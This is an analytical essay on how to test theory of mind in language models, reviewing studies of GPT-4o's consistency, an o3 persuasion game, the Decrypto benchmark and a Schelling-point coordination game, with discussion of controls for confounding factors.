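Both sides can accept that a player can do well without a causal model, since Riemer and colleagues' own tabular learner did. They disagree about premise 1, though partly just about words. The practical issue is how far good performance generalizes. Muchovej and colleagues argue that we could trust a model with a real theory of mind to make reasonable judgements in situations unlike its training data. A defender of the functional definition can demand the same by requiring a wide range of situations in premise 2. Most matrix-game studies fall well short of that range, because they use a handful of opponents in one or two games.

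Neither definition requires a model to resemble people. Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from matching their computations. They also describe a third, stronger possibility, in which the shared computation is a theory of how minds cause behaviour, and the model runs it backwards to infer mental states. They would rather test computations than answers, but they note that psychologists haven't settled which computation people use. Instead of using such a theory, people may imagine themselves in the other person's place or rely on learned cues. If so, a strict reading of Muchovej and colleagues' first premise might exclude some ordinary human mind-reading.

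Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be real competence. A model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general algorithm can still add, unlike one that only looks up memorised sums. Muchovej and colleagues avoid this mistake by testing for consistency. A model would pass their test if it expected people to seek out what they dislike and also inferred that people dislike whatever they seek out.

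### Testing for a causal model

Muchovej and colleagues tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on a very simple world. A character stands beside a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character has a belief about what is in each and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. The researchers tried all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and used the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket" as its prediction.

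GPT-4o's predictions most closely matched those of a rule-based model that combines beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. They were less close to a rule that always picks the box, although the box is the right answer 85% of the time. Muchovej and colleagues accept this as evidence that GPT-4o's predictions were coherent.

The researchers then moved the problem to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. The researchers treat the two settings as logically equivalent, so GPT-4o's answers in one should predict its answers in the other. The correlation was only 0.48 when GPT-4o predicted actions. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires and 0.39 when it had to infer both.

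However, the two worlds are not quite equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance. Suppose a reasoner predicts that people will avoid any film containing a genre they dislike, and otherwise follows the rule-based model. Its predictions would all be sensible, but their correlation between the two worlds would be about 0.41, lower than GPT-4o's 0.48. GPT-4o's correlation is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a general model of behaviour.

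The consistency test compares answers within one world, so it does not have this problem. If GPT-4o infers a desire from an action, it should predict the same action when given that desire. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, report that GPT-4o did this at the film festival for 83.5% of inferred desires, 81.1% of inferred beliefs and 88.9% of joint inferences. In the 2026 paper, they count such results as a failure because a consistent reasoner should score near 100%.

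That standard is too high for beliefs. Under their own rule-based model, someone who likes both genres always takes the earlier film, so no belief can explain why he waited for the later one. One sixth of the belief questions describe this case, so a reasoner who follows the rule-based model can score at most 83%. One whose answers were unrelated to the action would score 50%. By comparison, GPT-4o's 81.1% looks fairly consistent.

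GPT-4o did worse on a stricter test, in which the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate what it should have inferred, given its own predictions, and compared this with what it did infer. In the film festival scenario, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. In the fruit world, there was no positive correlation. This is better evidence against a single causal model, but the calculation gave every belief the same starting weight, whereas GPT-4o had read what the films really were and might reasonably have expected the character's beliefs to be true. It also had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning in writing.

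Some evidence, however, suggests that language models may have a general model of other minds, which should serve more than one task. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports experiments on the behaviour and internal workings of language models, and finds suggestive evidence that theory of mind and the ability to work out what a speaker means are functionally integrated.

### Succeeding without a theory of mind

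A model that counts its opponent's past moves can beat any opponent who favours one of them. To test whether a model does more than count, an experimenter can keep the history the same and change something that should affect the opponent's next move. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the experimenter could add to the prompt that the opponent will now earn three points for winning with scissors. If the model only counts past moves, its prediction won't change.

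A similar change can test for second-order beliefs. In the inspection game, an employee might work to get the employer to inspect less. That reason disappears if the employer can no longer see whether the employee worked. A model that still works in the same share of rounds after this change was probably not trying to influence the employer.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a game with no past moves to count. A persuader tries to make a target choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, which the target may like, dislike or not care about. The target knows only some of the nine effects. It will choose the persuader's proposal if told two particular facts, but will choose a different one if told everything.

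At first, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully and always chose the option that best fitted its values. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 65% of games when it could see the target's values and knowledge, but only 6% when it had to ask about them. Revealing facts at random wins up to 7.5% of games. People won 22% when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask. When they had to ask, people asked more questions per game than o3 (6.1 versus 4.7) and revealed fewer facts (2.5 versus 5.3).

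Then people played the target, using values the researchers assigned them. When persuaders couldn't see those values, o3 won 51% of games and humans won 34%. o3's lead over humans could be chance, but its rise from 6% against the program is far too large to be explained by chance. Persuading a person evidently doesn't require whatever o3 lacked against the program. Moore and colleagues think o3 relies on associations between cues and behaviour, and lacks the causal understanding needed to plan how to change someone's beliefs. They also accept that it may have failed against the program because of limits in planning or memory, or because the program's stock replies gave it little information.

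### Failing with a theory of mind

Millière and Rathkopf warn against treating every failure as evidence of a missing ability. An animal can fail the mirror test because it doesn't care about the mark on its forehead, and a student who can't solve a problem mentally may solve it easily with pen and paper. They call such obstacles auxiliary factors. Matrix games have several of these factors, and each needs its own control.

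| Possible cause of failure | Control | Result that would still suggest a problem with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Replace the opponent with a lottery that has known probabilities | The model chooses well against the lottery but badly against an opponent whose incentives imply the same probabilities |
| Long history | Replace the history with a short, accurate summary | The model still can't say what the opponent will do |
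| Preference for fairness | Reveal the opponent's move and let the model choose between the two remaining outcomes | The model takes the higher payoff here but not in the game |
| Ban on written reasoning | Let the same model reason in writing | The model reasons at length but still gets the opponent's beliefs wrong |

To control for fairness in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers can tell the model that the other player has cooperated. The model then chooses between 3 points for each player, and 5 for itself and none for the other. Because it already knows the other player's move, choosing 3 each reflects a preference or a habit, not a prediction. Asking the model to predict the other player's move would test its understanding separately.

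Preventing models from writing out their reasoning matters most for older results. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of this type can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that each extra token they write expands what they can compute. This may be why GPT-4 failed to take turns in Battle of the Sexes when it had to answer with one token.

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied similar controls to much newer models, outside matrix games. In one task, a model schedules five meetings for five people at the lowest cost, using only what one of them knows about the others' calendars. On matched cases, Claude Opus 5.5 identified everyone's beliefs perfectly but found the best schedule only 67.9% of the time. On a slightly different set of cases, giving it the correct beliefs raised its planning score from 68.9%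 to between 77% and 81%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 80% whether or not it was given the correct beliefs. Most of these failures therefore came from the scheduling, but a researcher who saw only the schedules could have attributed them to a lack of theory of mind.

In a household task, one of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, completed at most 2 of 40 jobs, even with the correct beliefs. In 35 of the 40, it never assigned anyone anything to do. But when the researchers gave it a person's beliefs and asked where that person would look for an object, it was right 216 times out of 218.

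The same controls can also reveal a real weakness in tracking beliefs. In the household stories, Claude Opus 5.5 got 71.2% of people's beliefs right from the full story, and 92.3% when Yin and colleagues listed the relevant information each person had received. It was wrong in 35.7% of cases where a person had learned nothing new and should have kept an old belief. Recognizing that the person still holds the old belief is close to the ability that the Sally-Anne test measures, and difficulty with arithmetic can't explain the errors.

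A control can also make a task too easy by supplying the inference the task is meant to test. Hu and colleagues distinguish spontaneous from prompted theory of mind. People readily see goals and emotions in shapes moving on a screen, while models often need an instruction to think about the other player. If such an instruction corrects a model's play, the model could already reason about the opponent to some extent but did not do so unprompted.

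### When people fail the same tests

In Moore and colleagues' study, human persuaders won only 22% of games, even though they could read the target's values and knowledge on the screen. People also often fail to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Strachan and colleagues in which people did worse on altered false-belief stories like Ullman's, though still much better than language models.

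If most people fail a test, failing it can't show that a model lacks what people have. It may still show that the model lacks a more demanding skill, such as planning a conversation several messages ahead. People show a theory of mind constantly in everyday life, which is a good reason to keep believing they have one when they lose a game. Even if a model has no such record, the same score doesn't prove that it lacks a theory of mind.

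Human results are more useful when they show which errors people make. A person who loses at the guess-two-thirds game by guessing 33 has still reasoned about others, while a guess of 90 would suggest that they misunderstood the rules. Comparisons between people and models also have to be fair. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people seemed better than language models at complicated grammar, but the people had received instructions and practice. Once the models were given a few examples, they did as well or better.

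Muchovej and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a perfectly consistent reasoner, but they do not report how consistent people are on the same questions. Until someone measures this, a low score can show that GPT-4o is less consistent than the ideal reasoner, but not that it is less consistent than people.

### Decrypto

Games with richer communication avoid some of these problems. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game for three players. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code such as 4-1-3 and gives one hint for the keyword matching each digit. Bob and Eve both hear the hints and guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she sees all earlier hints and codes. Eve wins if Bob guesses wrong twice or she guesses right twice within eight turns.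 Otherwise, Alice and Bob win.

In a payoff table, an action has fixed consequences for each combination of choices. Here, the value of a hint depends on what two listeners with different knowledge will make of it. Bob also benefits from a second-order belief, because Alice chooses her hints with Eve in mind. Lupu and colleagues show that he should weight each possible code by

*L*ᵃ × (1 − *E*)ᵇ

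*L* is how well the code fits the hints literally, and *E* is the chance that Eve would guess it. The exponents reflect how carefully Alice chooses her hints and how much a miscommunication or an interception would matter. Suppose both exponents are 1 and two codes fit the hints equally well, but Eve would guess the first 60% of the time and the second 10%. Their weights are then in the ratio 0.4 to 0.9, so Bob should give the second code a 69% chance.

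The researchers recorded ten games by human pairs and replayed them with models in Bob's or Eve's place. The human pairs won 40% of their games. Among the models playing Bob, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did best, winning 17%, while Llama 3.1 70B won 3%. Claude and DeepSeek R1 were the strongest Eves. Ten games is a small sample, but on this evidence the reasoning models played better than the older Llama.

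The models did worse on the theory-of-mind questions that Lupu and colleagues added. In one, Alice had to predict what Eve would guess. Eve found the code about 52% of the time, but every model except Llama predicted she would find it on nearly every turn. This included the first turn, when Eve had no earlier hints and could only pick one of 24 codes at random. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords did not help.

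A model that always expects Eve to guess the true code is clearly failing to separate its own knowledge from hers. An accuracy score would hide this failure, because the model is still right whenever Eve guesses correctly, which is about half the time. Llama allowed for Eve's ignorance, but its exact predictions were less accurate than those of the other models.

Two further questions were modelled on false-belief tests for children. After seeing the keywords, the model had to say what it had previously thought they were, or what another eavesdropper would think. Most models did well when any answer other than the true keywords counted as correct, with Llama slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. When the answer had to match the model's earlier guess, no model got more than 10% right. But the researchers asked each question separately, so the model could not see its earlier guess. A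 child who has just said "Smarties" can remember saying it, while the model had to reconstruct four words. A second eavesdropper also might not make the same four guesses. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence than Alice's predictions.

### Epistemic Schelling points

A Schelling point is an option that people choose because each expects the other to expect it, such as a famous landmark as a meeting place. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) built a game around this idea. Two copies of a model each receive a profession, such as tailor and surgeon, and see four words: "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". They win if they choose the same word without communicating. The best choice is meant to depend on what each copy knows.

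- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which fits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. Both should choose "scalpel".
- If neither knows, both should ignore their professions and choose "bicycle".

The game uses only four words and has no history, so the players have no arithmetic to do and no past moves to count. Only the players' knowledge changes between versions. In games with payoff tables, both players usually have the same information, so these games rarely test reasoning about what each player knows.

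Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models, using ten sets of words, three states of knowledge and three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time except when neither player knew the other's profession. In that condition, it often failed unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most other models succeeded in 20% to 30% of games when only one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, they succeeded in 10% to 30% with that prompt and almost never without it. When only one player knew, the most common mistake was that this player didn't account for the other's ignorance. In many other failures, the written reasoning correctly described what both players knew, but the players still chose different words.

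Forgetting that a player doesn't know something is the same kind of error as Alice's in Decrypto, and it is harder to explain away than most failures in matrix games. The third condition is less convincing. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon, and a surgeon who sees "fabric" could guess that the other player is a tailor. If both then chose "stitches", they would win the game without giving the expected answer, "bicycle". Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, so nobody knows how often human pairs would choose it.

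The design may also explain part of Gemini's lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word lists, so they reflect its own associations between words and professions, and it also judged the written reasoning. Every model played with a copy of itself, which has the same associations. Lupu and colleagues showed how much shared associations can matter, using two simple programs that choose hints by word similarity. Each program communicated perfectly with its own copy without reasoning about anyone's beliefs, but neither won a game when paired with the recorded human players.
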